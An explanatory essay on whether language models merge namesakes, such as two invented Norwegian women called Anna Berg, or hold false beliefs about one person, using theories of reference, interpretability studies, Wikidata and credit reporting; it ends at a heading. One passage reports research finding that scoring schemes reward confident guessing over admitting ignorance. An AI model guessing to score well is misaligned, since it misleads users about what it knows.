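# Whether language models merge distinct people and things or hold false beliefs about one

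## What is the difference between merging two people and being wrong about one?

When a language model gives a false answer about a person, it may have merged two people, so that it attributes facts about one to the other. Or it may distinguish the person from everyone else and simply have a fact about her wrong. Philosophers have long studied the merging of two things in human thought, which they call conflation or confusion, and people who maintain catalogues and credit records deal with it daily. It is harder to diagnose in a language model, because the model has no readable entry for each person that someone could check.

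In an invented example, two Norwegian women are named Anna Berg. One is a chemist who grew up in Oslo, and the other is a figure skater who grew up in Tromsø. A user asks a model about Anna Berg and gets twelve statements. Seven come from texts about the chemist: her doctorate, her supervisor, her university post, her work on catalysts, her patents, a textbook and a prize. Five come from texts about the skater: a childhood in Tromsø, a national title, a coach, a knee injury and an early retirement. The model presents all twelve as facts about one woman, including "The chemist Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø."

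A second model also gives the user twelve statements, but all twelve come from texts about the chemist, and five are wrong. She took her first degree in Tromsø, and the editor of a conference programme carelessly wrote that she grew up there. Other writers were wrong about the year of her doctorate, her supervisor's name, the title of her textbook and the number of her patents. None of these errors involves the skater, yet this model also produces "The chemist Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø."

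Both models produce the same false sentence, word for word. An examiner who checks their statements against the chemist's CV will give each model seven out of twelve. To tell whether a model has merged two people or is wrong about one, the examiner has to look at where the information came from and what else the model does with it.

### The terms

The *referent* of a name is the person or thing that the name is about, and a thought can have a referent in the same way. When a neighbour remarks that Maria is away this week, the referent of "Maria" is the woman next door. (Theories of reference disagree about how a name keeps its referent once most of the information attached to it is wrong.)

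*Merger* means treating two people or things as one. A supply teacher merges two twins if she meets one on Monday and the other on Tuesday and thinks she has met the same pupil twice. Unnsteinsson (2016), in *Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity*, calls this combinatory confusion. In his example, identical twins Bill and Biff trick an acquaintance into believing they are a single man called Phil. The acquaintance never sees them together and has spent equal time with each, so neither is the main source of his beliefs about "Phil".

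*Splitting*, which Unnsteinsson calls separatory confusion, is the reverse mistake of treating one person or thing as two. Somebody who exchanges emails with Liz and speaks on the phone to Mrs Moran in accounts, without realising that they are the same person, has split her. Both mistakes can happen without names. In one of Unnsteinsson's examples, a dog chases a rabbit that vanishes behind a rock just as a second, similar rabbit runs out, and the dog carries on as if it were chasing one animal. In another, a dog with a bone in its mouth mistakes the bone's reflection in a pond for a second bone. *Namesakes*, different people or things that share a name, are therefore a common cause of mergers but not part of the definition.

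A *false belief about a single referent* is a mistake about one person or thing that the believer keeps distinct from all others. For example, the neighbour may think Maria is Spanish when she is Portuguese, without ever having mixed her up with anyone else.

*Misidentification* means mistaking one person or thing for another. For example, a woman might wave at a stranger across the street because she thinks it is her sister. She has not merged the two women, since she would realise her mistake at once if her sister walked up beside her. Similarly, a model misidentifies somebody if it answers a question about the skater with facts about the chemist's life, but its other answers show that it keeps the two apart. Coliva and Belleri use the word differently, applying it to a man, Charles, who has beliefs about Mont Blanc but fails to recognise the mountain when he sees it one day. In the terms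 above, Charles has split one mountain into two.

Philosophers often describe this using *mental files*. A mental file holds the information that a thinker takes to be about one object, and some of that information can be false without changing which object the file is about. In Coliva and Belleri's example, Charles's file on Mont Blanc may include the false claim that it is the world's tallest mountain, but it is still a file on Mont Blanc. Someone with a false belief about one person has a file of information from that person with a wrong entry in it, whereas someone who has merged two people has a single file of information from both, and each entry may be true of one of them.

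Files, thoughts and beliefs are terms for human minds, and whether a language model has any of them is a separate question. The diagnosis can begin without answering it, because a model's statements about Anna Berg can form the same pattern as those of a person with one file on her or a person with two.

### How a model comes to produce facts about people

During training, the model receives text in short pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After training, the model no longer has the texts, only the weights. Its information about the chemist's home town is a tendency to assign a high probability to "Oslo" after certain words.

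Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how such tendencies form by training small models on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Their progress then stalled for a time almost proportional to the number of people. They learned which birthplace went with which person only after this stall. Zucchet and colleagues argue that the mechanism for recall develops during the stall. Following earlier work, they describe this mechanism in three steps. First, an early layer of the network combines the tokens of a name into a single internal representation. That representation then serves as a query to later layers, which work somewhat like a table of keys and values. Finally, the model selects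 the attribute needed to complete the sentence.

On this account, the name works as a lookup key, which makes namesakes a problem. "Anna Berg" is the same string in a chemistry journal and on the sports pages, so only the surrounding words can separate the two women. Models can use those words, at least in favourable cases. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-2 7B's internal representations of "Georgia" the country and "Georgia" the US state. The two were mixed at the entrance to the network but clearly separate eight layers later. A shared name therefore makes a merger possible but not inevitable. However, a great deal of text exists about both Georgias, so this result gives little reason to expect the same separation for two women who each appear on a handful of web pages.

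The experiments on how models learn facts do not help much here, because they exclude people who share a name, like the two Anna Bergs. Zucchet and colleagues gave everyone a unique name. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) also uses unique full names for its 10,000 synthetic people, with the stated aim of ensuring disambiguation. That is a sensible choice for studying recall.

The weights hold no explicit record for each person, then, but this needs qualifying. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for single neurons tied to single entities, using 200 popular people, places and other things. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, they found that suppressing certain neurons damaged recall about the matching entity but barely affected recall about others; 131 of the 200 candidates passed this test. They also replaced the name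 in a question with a placeholder and artificially activated the entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer was among the model's five most likely continuations 63.3% of the time with the matching neuron activated, compared with 1.8% with the wrong neuron.

This is the closest thing found so far to a label for a model's facts about an entity, but the effect was weaker in the other models, and the facts themselves are spread over the rest of the network. Not every entity has its own neuron, since Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share one in the paper's list.

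### Slips and guesses

Some false statements come from neither a merger nor a false belief, so diagnosing the Tromsø sentence requires ruling out two other explanations first.

A *slip* is a wrong answer from a model that answers correctly when the question is worded differently. Parents slip when they call the younger child by the elder's name. A model slips if it answers "Tromsø" when a user asks where the chemist Anna Berg grew up, but "Oslo" when the user asks for her home town. The model had the right information, but one wording failed to bring it out. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) turn this pattern into a formal test in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*.

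A model can also give a wrong answer by guessing, with no stored belief behind it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. It is far-fetched to attribute these answers to confusion with a second Adam Kalai or to a settled false belief, since a settled belief would hardly produce three different dates.

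Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns from a large body of text. Birthdays are hard to learn because they follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them does not help with the next. For facts like these, the paper derives that the share a model gets wrong after the first stage should be at least about as large as the share that appears exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The second stage refines the model, often to reduce such errors, but the usual tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

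Zucchet and colleagues found that their small models began giving confident wrong answers about people absent from the training data at the same time as they acquired correct knowledge about the people in it. A model that has learned many biographies can therefore supply a plausible home town for an Anna Berg it has no information about. Tromsø is a reasonable guess for a Norwegian name, and it might match the skater's home town by chance.

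A false sentence could therefore come from a merger, a false belief about a single referent, a slip or a guess. These can occur together, since a model that has merged the two women may still guess at details that neither set of texts covered.

### Repair and prediction

Distinguishing a merger from a false belief matters in practice because they need different repairs. Wikidata, the free database behind much of Wikipedia, is a useful example because it keeps one explicit record per entity. In September 2023 it had more than 106 million records, over 10 million of them for human beings. Correcting a wrong home town in an otherwise sound record takes one edit. *Conflations and duplications in Wikidata items* (Pellizzari di San Girolamo, 2023) describes the repair when one record combines two people: an editor has to split it by going through the names, descriptions, statements and links by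 hand and moving everything that belongs to the other person.

Suppose somebody applies the one-edit repair to the merged Anna Berg and changes Tromsø to Oslo. The chemist's home town is now right, but she still has the skater's title, coach, knee injury and early retirement. Users who ask about the skater's home town now also get Oslo, when the correct answer is Tromsø.

Merging two people also leads to different further errors than being wrong about one. If the model only has a false belief that the chemist comes from Tromsø, that belief can only cause errors that follow from it. For example, the model might place her school north of the Arctic Circle. If the model has merged the two women, it should also attribute facts about the skater to the chemist that have nothing to do with home towns, and it should credit the skater with the chemist's patents. Some of the combined facts will conflict.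 Wikidata's editors search for records with two dates of birth for this reason, but such a record doesn't prove a merger, because "1933" and "1 March 1933" may be the same date at different precision, and sources do disagree about the same person.

Pellizzari di San Girolamo notes that mergers are most likely when people who share a name lived at the same time and worked in the same field, and he gives the example of two geologists who taught at the same university. These mergers are presumably also the hardest to notice, because a chemist credited with another chemist's papers just looks productive, whereas a skating title would stand out. A model can also copy a merger that somebody else made, as an automated script does on Wikidata when it copies from a merged record in an outside database.

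Credit reporting gives the clearest example of how merging two people can harm them. Companies match debts and court records to individuals, and people can lose a loan, a flat or a job because of errors in the reports. The CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion from the US regulator of consumer finance, warned companies against matching by first and last name alone. It cited a court's observation that more than 125,000 people called David Smith may live in the United States. The risk is higher for Hispanic people, because 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population, while 319 are needed to cover a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. In one case that the CFPB recounts, the credit bureau TransUnion reported that a consumer's name matched an entry on a government sanctions list, although its own files contained information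 showing that the entry concerned somebody else.

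## What decides whom a name is about when the information attached to it is wrong?

"The chemist Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø" can express a false belief about the chemist only if it is about her. Few people would doubt that it is if the model's five errors were ordinary mistakes, but there is room for doubt when the five statements are true of another woman with the same name. Philosophers disagree about what ties a name to one person, and their theories lead to different diagnoses of the same twelve statements. The theories concern human speakers, so for now we treat the model as one.

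### Descriptions and clusters of descriptions

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, thought an ordinary name was short for a description. Someone who uses "Napoleon" might have in mind "the emperor of the French who lost at Waterloo", and the name then refers to whoever fits that description. This explains how people can talk about the dead, whom they cannot point to. It also explains why astronomers learned something when they found that Hesperus, the evening star, is Phosphorus, the morning star. They learned that two different descriptions fit the same planet.

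But the theory has trouble with error. If "Aristotle" means "the teacher of Alexander the Great", then "Aristotle taught Alexander" is true by definition, and no historian could discover that it is false. Frege also noticed that speakers differ in the description they would give. Many could not settle on one.

John Searle's "Proper Names" (1958) offers a looser version, in which a name is associated with a cluster of descriptions. Its bearer has to fit enough of them, but no single one is essential. According to *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity* (2012), Searle's answer to whether names are logically connected to the characteristics of their bearers is "yes, in a loose sort of way".

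In *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 Princeton lectures, Kripke restated the cluster theory as a vote. Each thing a speaker believes about Anna Berg has a weight, and each real person's score is the total weight of the beliefs that are true of her. If exactly one person gets most of the total weight, the speaker's "Anna Berg" refers to her. If nobody does, the name refers to no one. Kripke compares the beliefs to members of a corporation, some of whom hold more stock than others, while some hold only non-voting stock. He thought unequal weights more plausible, but P. F. Strawson, who defended the theory, gave every belief the same weight and required only a large enough plurality.

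On the cluster theory, a name refers to whoever best fits the speaker's beliefs taken together, so some of those beliefs can be false. But a speaker with enough false beliefs would end up talking about somebody else. If a person's beliefs about Walter Scott fitted Salvador Dalí much better than Scott, that person's "Walter Scott" would refer to Dalí.

### Gödel, Peano and the wrong author

Many people have heard only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke asked his audience to imagine that an unknown man called Schmidt had actually written the proof, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and was given the credit. On the description theory, people who say "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" are then talking about Schmidt, and what they say is true. Kripke thought this was plainly wrong. In his view, they are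 talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him.

This verdict rests on an intuition that not everybody shares. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004), Edouard Machery and colleagues found that students in New Jersey gave Kripke's answer to versions of the story more often than students in Hong Kong did.

The argument also works with a real case. People credit the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano with the axioms for the natural numbers that bear his name. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and that Peano credited him in footnotes that readers later ignored. A student may have heard nothing about Peano except that he discovered these axioms. The only item in the student's cluster is then true of Dedekind, so the cluster theory implies that the student has a true belief about Dedekind, whereas Kripke holds that the student has a false belief about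 Peano.

This case helps distinguish a merger from a false belief. The student's one piece of information describes Dedekind's achievement, and he might never have received it without Dedekind's work. Yet he has not merged the two mathematicians. He may know Dedekind from another course as the man who defined the real numbers by cuts, and never confuse the two. A false belief about one person can therefore originate in what another person did.

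The same could happen to the chemist. Suppose an editor writing her entry for a reference work mistakenly copies "grew up in Tromsø" from a profile of the skater. A reader who sees only the finished entry now believes that the chemist grew up in Tromsø. The information came from the skater's life and is true of her, but the reader has never read about the skater and so can't have merged her with the chemist. An examiner who traces the Tromsø sentence back to the skater's childhood has therefore not yet found a merger. The examiner also needs to know whether the text that the reader (or the model) saw was about the skater or was already a mistaken text about the chemist.

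Kripke had further objections to the idea that a speaker's information picks out the referent:

- It may fit too many people. Someone who can say of Richard Feynman only that he is "a physicist or something" still uses the name for Feynman, although the description fits thousands of others.
- It may fit nobody. Biblical scholars, he reports, think that Jonah was a real prophet, but that no one was ever swallowed by a big fish and that the rest of the story is legend too. The name still refers to the prophet.

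The second model's five errors about the chemist are harmless in this way. We can know whom they are about without finding a woman they describe correctly.

Defenders of the description theory could propose that "Gödel" means "the man to whom people commonly attribute the incompleteness proof", which would fit Gödel even if Schmidt wrote the proof. Kripke replied that this is circular, because people attribute the proof to Gödel by saying "Gödel proved it", and the name must already refer to him when they say so. The new description can also fit the wrong person. Most experts may by now credit Dedekind with the axioms, so a student who had learned the outdated story would again be referring to Dedekind when he says "Peano", although his mistaken belief is about Peano.

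Searle later objected that Kripke had made the theory look weaker than it is. Course notes from the University of Washington side with Searle, saying that Kripke requires his opponent to describe the bearer in purely qualitative terms, without mentioning other people's use of the name, a restriction Searle never proposed. Without that restriction, a speaker could use a description like "the man my teachers called Gödel", which gives the right answer about Schmidt. But this description relies on other people's use of the name, which is what Kripke said decides whom the name is about. Dayley, in *By Gödel I Do Not Mean Schmidt*, argues along these lines that Searle's answer only strengthens Kripke's case.

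### The chain of communication

In Kripke's own picture, a name begins with what he calls a baptism. Parents name a baby and talk about her to their friends, and the name spreads in a chain from one speaker to the next. A later speaker refers to her because the chain leads back to her, even if everything he believes about her is false. He doesn't have to remember who told him about her. He only has to intend, when he picks up the name, to use it for the same person as the speaker he got it from. Kripke gives the example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. The man has started a new chain, so his "Napoleon" does not refer to the emperor.

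On Kripke's view, whom a name is about depends on the actual chain through which the speaker got it, not on what the speaker believes about that chain. In one example, a man learns the name "Cicero" from people who use it for the Roman orator. He later comes to think, wrongly, that he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy and has never heard of the orator. Strawson had allowed a speaker to borrow a reference from someone else, but only through a description such as "the man Jones calls Cicero", which would pick out the spy. Kripke holds that the man is still talking about the orator.

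The picture deals easily with two women called Anna Berg, as long as speakers keep them apart. Kripke was sympathetic to treating names that sound the same but belong to different people as different names, much as "bank" can be two words. Counted this way, the chemist's parents started one name "Anna Berg" and the skater's parents started another. Chemists use the first and sports reporters use the second, and context normally shows which name a speaker is using.

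It is much less clear what happens when one reader picks up both names and takes them for one. The man in the Cicero example only thinks he got the name from Jones. Suppose he had also heard it from Jones, and had intended each time to use it for whomever the speaker meant. He could not do both, since one speaker meant the orator and the other meant the spy. Kripke gives no rule for this case, and he said he was offering a better picture than the description theory, not a full set of conditions for reference.

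Kripke also doubted whether a causal chain is always enough to make a name refer to someone. Suppose a teacher tells her class that "George Smith" was the first person to square the circle. She picked the name at random, but her neighbour is also called George Smith. There is a causal path from the neighbour to the pupils, but Kripke was not sure that they now have a false belief about him. Similarly, when a model guesses and invents a plausible claim under somebody's name, the claim may not be about that person.

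### Madagascar and the dominant source

Evans (1973), in *The Causal Theory of Names*, agreed that a name needs a causal link to its bearer but disagreed with Kripke about where that link lies. In his most famous example, "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard from sailors and applied the name to the island. *Proper name change* explains why this is a problem for Kripke. Marco Polo stood at the end of a chain leading back to the mainland, so on Kripke's picture his "Madagascar" referred to the mainland. People today stand at the end of a chain leading back to Marco Polo, so their "Madagascar" should also refer to the mainland, but it refers to the island. The aardvark condition does not solve this problem, because Marco Polo meant to follow the existing usage.

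University of Washington course notes on the paper identify the baptism as the weak point, since a name can come to refer to something other than the thing that first received it. Evans gives a simpler example. Two mothers name their newborns, a nurse then accidentally switches the babies, and nobody ever finds out. The man everyone knows as Jack has his name only because a woman once gave it to a different baby, but it would be absurd to insist that all his friends are talking about the other man.

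Evans also thought that requiring only a causal chain makes reference too easy. Suppose somebody in a pub overhears a conversation about someone called Louis and asks what Louis did next. He is clearly asking about the man under discussion. But Evans found it close to magic that, on the causal theory, the chain alone would make him still refer to that same Louis years later, when he had forgotten the conversation and was hopelessly muddled about the name.

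His alternative starts from the information that a speaker associates with a name. The source of each piece is the person whose life or actions caused the speaker to have it. The *dominant source* is the source of most of the information, or of the most important part of it, and a speaker usually intends to refer to that person. Fitting the information doesn't make someone its source. A stranger on another continent might happen to match everything someone believes about the chemist, but none of that information came from her.

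Evans set a further condition for a name to belong to someone in a whole community. According to Sfetcu's *La théorie causale de la référence de Gareth Evans*, the members must know that they share a practice of using the name to refer to that person. One confused reader therefore can't change whom the chemist's colleagues mean by "Anna Berg". But if enough people make the same mistake and pass it on, the name can come to refer to something else in public use, as "Madagascar" did.

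Evans distinguished having a false belief about one person from confusing two people. In his example, a man gets to know someone slightly. That person's identical twin then takes his place, and the man gets to know the twin well without noticing the change. At first, nearly all the man's information comes from the original acquaintance, so if he believes that this acquaintance is in the room when it is really the twin, he has a false belief about the original acquaintance. Later, neither twin is the dominant source of his information, and Evans says that he has then confused them. Eventually, most of his information comes from the second twin. He is then right about who is in the room but has a false belief about when they first met.

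A mistake about one person can thus gradually turn into a merger, and then into a mistake about somebody else, although the speaker does nothing differently. Evans did not think that counting pieces of information settles whom the name is about. Information spread over a person's whole life can outweigh a lot of detail about one part of it, and the speaker's reason for being interested in the person matters too. If an impostor had taken Napoleon's place after his exile on Elba, historians would have false beliefs about who fought at Waterloo, because most of what they know would still come from the original Napoleon. If the impostor had instead replaced him when he was an obscure young officer, before the famous victories, historians would be using "Napoleon" to refer to the impostor, and their false beliefs would be about the impostor's early career.

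Kripke answered the Madagascar case in an addendum to the published lectures. People use names to communicate, so a speaker normally means to use a name as others passed it on to him. Once speakers everywhere use "Madagascar" for an island, their present intention to refer to the island overrides the distant link to the mainland. This gives the right answer, but Kripke relies on "overrides" much as Evans relies on "dominant". Kripke said the matter needed fuller discussion.

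The philosopher Michael Devitt kept the chain but gave it more than one starting point. On his account, speakers attach a name to its bearer again whenever they use it in her presence. The sailors and settlers who called the island "Madagascar" while standing on it attached the name to the island over and over, until those occasions outnumbered the older ones. Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, agrees with Evans and Devitt in dropping the requirement of a single baptism, but finds two faults in Evans's replacement. The first, the "qua-problem", is that a causal path from the chemist is also a path from her face, her voice and her laboratory, so causation alone does not select the whole woman. The second is that the dominant source is sometimes the wrong person. This might happen with Peano. The student's only information about him exists because of Dedekind's discovery,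 so a strict search for sources could still lead to Dedekind. Evans could perhaps reply that the information reached the student through what Peano published, but then he needs a way to decide where along the path to stop.

*Madagascar revisited* (2014) explains the difference between Madagascar and Gödel by two sorts of belief and intention. A belief can be *de re*, about a particular thing, or *de dicto*, roughly that something or other fits a description. Sailors who called the island "Madagascar" had a particular island in front of them. People who credit Gödel with the incompleteness proof have no belief about Schmidt in particular, who merely fits a description they would give. The merged Anna Berg looks more like Madagascar in this respect, because her five skating statements come from texts about a particular skater.

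Sainsbury (2025) identifies a further difficulty in Evans's later work. Evans held that it is easy to become able to refer to someone by name, but that thinking about her requires more. These views conflict if using a name is enough for thinking about its bearer, and Sainsbury argues that they do conflict. Someone who has only overheard the name "Anna Berg" may be able to ask about her before he has any belief about her that could be false.

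### Taking one person for another

A speaker can be wrong about whom he is looking at without being confused in his use of names. In Kripke's example, two men see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." Kripke calls the person a name refers to its *semantic referent*, which here is Jones. But in a sense the two men are also talking about Smith, since he is the man they are watching.

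In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), Kripke explained this by two intentions. The speakers have a general intention to use "Jones" for Jones and, at that moment, a specific intention to talk about the man they see, Smith, who is the *speaker's referent*. They believe that both intentions pick out the same man. Their "Jones" still names only Jones, so "Jones is raking the leaves" is false of him, although it conveys something true about Smith. Kripke notes that a speaker in this position would withdraw the statement if he learned the facts.

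The same thing could happen with the two Anna Bergs. A colleague of the chemist sees the skater limping across a station and says, "Anna Berg has hurt her knee." He is using the name to refer to the chemist, and the statement is false of her. He has mistaken the skater for the chemist, but his other beliefs about the chemist are unaffected.

Sydney Shoemaker defined this kind of error in *Self-Reference and Self-Awareness* (1968). A speaker makes it when he knows that some particular thing has a property, but wrongly says that *a* has it only because he takes that thing to be *a*. In an example that Shoemaker developed from Ludwig Wittgenstein, a man might see a broken arm beside him after an accident and think it is his own, when it is his neighbour's. He knows that an arm is broken but is mistaken about whose it is. But if he says that he has toothache, he can't have noticed somebody's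 toothache and been mistaken about whose it was.

James Pryor's *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* (1999) separates two forms of the error. In the first, a person's belief rests partly on mistaking one particular thing for another. A reader of the skater's profile may think "this woman grew up in Tromsø", add "this woman is the chemist", and conclude that the chemist grew up in Tromsø. In the second, the person has reason to think that something has a property but is wrong about which thing has it. Pryor's example is a man who smells skunk in his garden and decides that a small animal he can see is the skunk. There are skunks in the garden, but that animal isn't one of them, and the man hasn't mistaken it for any particular skunk. Similarly, a reader with no other woman in mind might find "A. Berg, Tromsø" in an old school register and assume that it refers to the chemist.

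A person can also have a false belief about someone without confusing her with anyone else. One reader believes that the chemist grew up in Tromsø because he read that about her in the careless conference programme. He still has that reason after learning that there is also a skater called Anna Berg, whereas the reader of the skater's profile no longer has a reason for his belief once he learns that the skater is another woman.

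One person in a chain can also confuse two people without those further along doing so. The editor who copied the skater's home town into the chemist's entry mistook one woman for the other. His readers trusted a sentence about the chemist and so formed an ordinary false belief about her. This is like Peano's case, with the editor as the one who confused two people.

### The twelve statements under each theory

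The table applies these accounts to a speaker who makes twelve claims about someone she identifies only as "Anna Berg". In each split, the larger number counts claims drawn from texts about the chemist, and the rest come from texts about the skater. Each claim is true only of the woman its source text describes. The single description in the top row is "the chemist who holds the patents". Kripke's chain has two rows because the answer depends on whose usage the speaker means to follow.

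| Account | 11 to 1 | 7 to 5 | 6 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single description | One false belief about the chemist | Five false beliefs about the chemist | Six false beliefs about the chemist |
| Cluster, equal votes | One false belief about the chemist | Five false beliefs about the chemist | No verdict: the name refers to nobody |
| Kripke's chain, speaker follows the chemist's colleagues | One false belief about the chemist | Five false beliefs about the chemist | Six false beliefs about the chemist |
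| Kripke's chain, speaker follows both groups | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Evans's dominant source | One false belief about the chemist | False beliefs if the chemist is dominant, merger if neither woman is | Merger, unless one woman's information matters more |
| Speaker's reference | No verdict without knowing whom the speaker has in mind | The same | The same |
| Shoemaker and Pryor | One misidentification, if the name refers to the chemist and the error rests on a mistaken identity | Five, on the same conditions | Six, on the same conditions |

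The cluster theory does badly on the case that matters most, because it can't distinguish a merger from false beliefs about one person. In the 7 to 5 split, seven of the twelve statements are true of the chemist. Seven are also true of her in the contrast case, where all twelve come from texts about her and five are wrong. Under the theory, a name refers to whoever fits most of the statements, or to nobody if no one does, so both models count as having five false beliefs about her.

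Giving some of the information more weight can change whom the name refers to, but it doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the childhood in Tromsø and the national title count for three votes each and everything else counts for one. The skater then has nine of the sixteen votes and the chemist has seven. The name now refers to the skater, and the doctorate, patents and textbook become seven false beliefs about her.

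On Kripke's picture, the split makes no difference. A speaker who picked up the name from the chemist's colleagues, and always means to use it as they do, has false beliefs about the chemist however much he reads about skating. That seems right for one stray fact, but it is harder to accept when half of what he believes comes from reading about somebody else. The picture also doesn't settle whom a speaker means if he follows both groups' usage equally. A language model learns from both chemistry journals and sports pages, so its position looks more like that of the second speaker.

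Only Evans's account allows for merger, and it is hardest to apply to the 7 to 5 split. The chemist has more statements, but all seven concern her working life. The skater's five cover her life from childhood to retirement, and Evans held that breadth can outweigh detail. He meant dominance to reflect how a speaker would respond to learning the truth. On hearing that there are two Anna Bergs, one speaker might say he had been wrong about where the chemist grew up, while another might be unable to say which woman he had been talking about.

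## Is confusing two things just the false belief that they are one?

A reader who has merged the two Anna Bergs behaves as if he believed that the chemist is the skater, and the easiest explanation for his mistakes is that he does believe it. If that is right, a merger is itself a false belief. The contrast would then be between two kinds of false belief, one about who is who and one about a single person's life, such as where the chemist grew up.

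Some philosophers think that confusing two people cannot just be the false belief that they are one. They argue that to believe the chemist is the skater, the reader needs separate concepts of the chemist and the skater, and a reader who has merged them has only one concept for both. The disagreement affects what it would take to correct him. If he only has a false belief, he can give it up when he hears the truth, but if he lacks separate concepts of the two women, he has to form them first.

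### Two models of confusion

Unnsteinsson defends the view that confusion is false belief, and calls it the Frege model. It applies to someone who has two attitudes at the same time, such as beliefs, hopes or fears, one about *a* and one about *b*. She is confused if one of these conditions holds:

- *a* and *b* are the same thing, and she believes that they are different or fails to believe that they are the same.
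- *a* and *b* are different things, and she believes that they are the same or fails to believe that they are different.

The definition covers splitting and merging, but also people who have not decided whether they are thinking about one thing or two, and Unnsteinsson accepts this. In his example, Lois Lane hopes that Superman will save her and wonders whether Clark Kent has read Shakespeare, but has not decided whether they are the same man. He counts her as confused, partly because she would deny that her hope and her question are about the same man.

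This makes the definition too broad for diagnosing a merger. Suppose a reader has heard of a chemist and a skater, both called Anna Berg, and has never considered whether they are the same woman. He lacks the belief that they are different, so he meets the second condition, although he has not transferred any facts from one to the other. The stronger version of the Frege model, in which he believes that they are the same, is the relevant one here.

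The rival view comes from Ruth Millikan, who explains thought in terms of biological functions. A heart thumps and adds to the body's weight, but its *proper function* is to pump blood, because pumping blood explains why animals still have hearts. A heart that fails to pump is still a heart, but a defective one. Millikan thinks the main job of cognition is to recognise things when we meet them again in new circumstances. The function of a concept of a person is to collect information about one individual, and the concept is defective if it collects information about two.

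On this view, confusion is a distinct kind of error, prior to true and false belief. A child who thinks that her twin uncles are one man has a faulty concept of them, whatever beliefs she goes on to form with it. Goodman, in *Confusion and Explanation*, describes Millikan's ideal as a mind with exactly one concept for each thing and one thing for each concept. A mind falls short of this ideal when it merges several things under one concept or splits one thing between several concepts.

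Unnsteinsson makes this idea precise in his "Millikan model", which he does not present as a full account of her theory. In the model, a representation is confused if the number of things it applies to differs from the number its user in effect takes it to apply to. When a dog chases two rabbits as if they were one, the function of its representation is to represent one continuous animal, but it represents a scattered object made up of both rabbits.

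### Can someone with one concept believe that two people are one?

The main objection to the Frege model comes from Millikan and from Joseph Camp, who wrote a book on confusion. It uses the twins Bill and Biff, whose acquaintance takes them for one man called Phil. Suppose, as the Frege model requires, that he believes that Bill is Biff. He has only one concept, which he expresses as "Phil", so he has to form this belief with that concept. There seem to be three possibilities:

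- "Phil" refers only to Bill. The acquaintance then has no way of thinking about Biff. The nearest he can come to the belief is "Phil is Phil", which means that Bill is Bill and is true.
- "Phil" refers only to Biff, and the same problem arises with the twins reversed.
- "Phil" refers to both twins together. But to believe that Bill is Biff, he would need a thought of Bill and a separate thought of Biff, and he still has only one.

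None of these gives him the false belief that Bill is Biff. Camp and Millikan conclude that merging two people can't consist in falsely believing that they are one.

Unnsteinsson offers two replies. One is that "Phil" might be ambiguous without the acquaintance knowing it. "Phil" may refer to Bill when Bill is standing in front of the acquaintance and no one is thinking about Biff, and it may refer to Biff on another day. The acquaintance could then connect the two uses in a false belief. But some philosophers think thoughts cannot be ambiguous in the way words can, so Unnsteinsson does not rely on this reply.

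His main reply distinguishes the confused person's language from that of whoever describes him. A theorist who used the name "Phil" as if it belonged to someone would share the confusion, so she may only quote the name. To describe the situation, she needs the names "Bill" and "Biff", which the acquaintance would probably adopt himself if someone explained the trick to him. In her language, she can say that the acquaintance believes that Bill is Biff, even though he has no sentence or thought of his own that expresses this.

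This belief is implicit, and Unnsteinsson distinguishes two kinds of implicit belief. Someone who knows that there are eight planets implicitly believes that there are fewer than fifty, because she could work it out at once. The acquaintance could not work out that he takes Bill to be Biff. His belief is more like a bias or a rule of inference, which guides how he moves between thoughts but is not itself one of them. We attribute it to him because it explains what he does. For example, if a woman called Bella confuses the twins and greets Biff with "Hi, Bill", people will naturally say that she thinks the man in front of her is Bill.

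Unnsteinsson calls this a local form of *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Daniel Dennett applies the view to beliefs in general, but Unnsteinsson needs it only for names that someone is confused about. The view also lets him describe animals and infants as confused without assuming they have a concept of identity.

The reply is strongest when the confused person has another way to pick out each twin. The acquaintance can look at Biff, remember an evening with Bill, and think "this man is that man". He then has two representations, one from perception and one from memory, and the thought is false. Unnsteinsson also points out, following Papineau and Shea, that people can wonder whether Bill is Biff or suppose it for the sake of argument. Millikan holds that there are no judgements of identity, only acts of treating two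 thoughts as being about the same thing. Wondering doesn't seem to be such an act, because someone who is wondering hasn't yet treated the two thoughts as being about the same thing or about different things.

A reader who has met the Anna Bergs only in print has fewer such resources. He has no faces to compare, and if he has forgotten where he read each fact, he may have no memory that picks out one woman rather than the other. We could then justify saying that he believes the chemist is the skater only by how well this belief explains his behaviour.

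### What would the belief explain?

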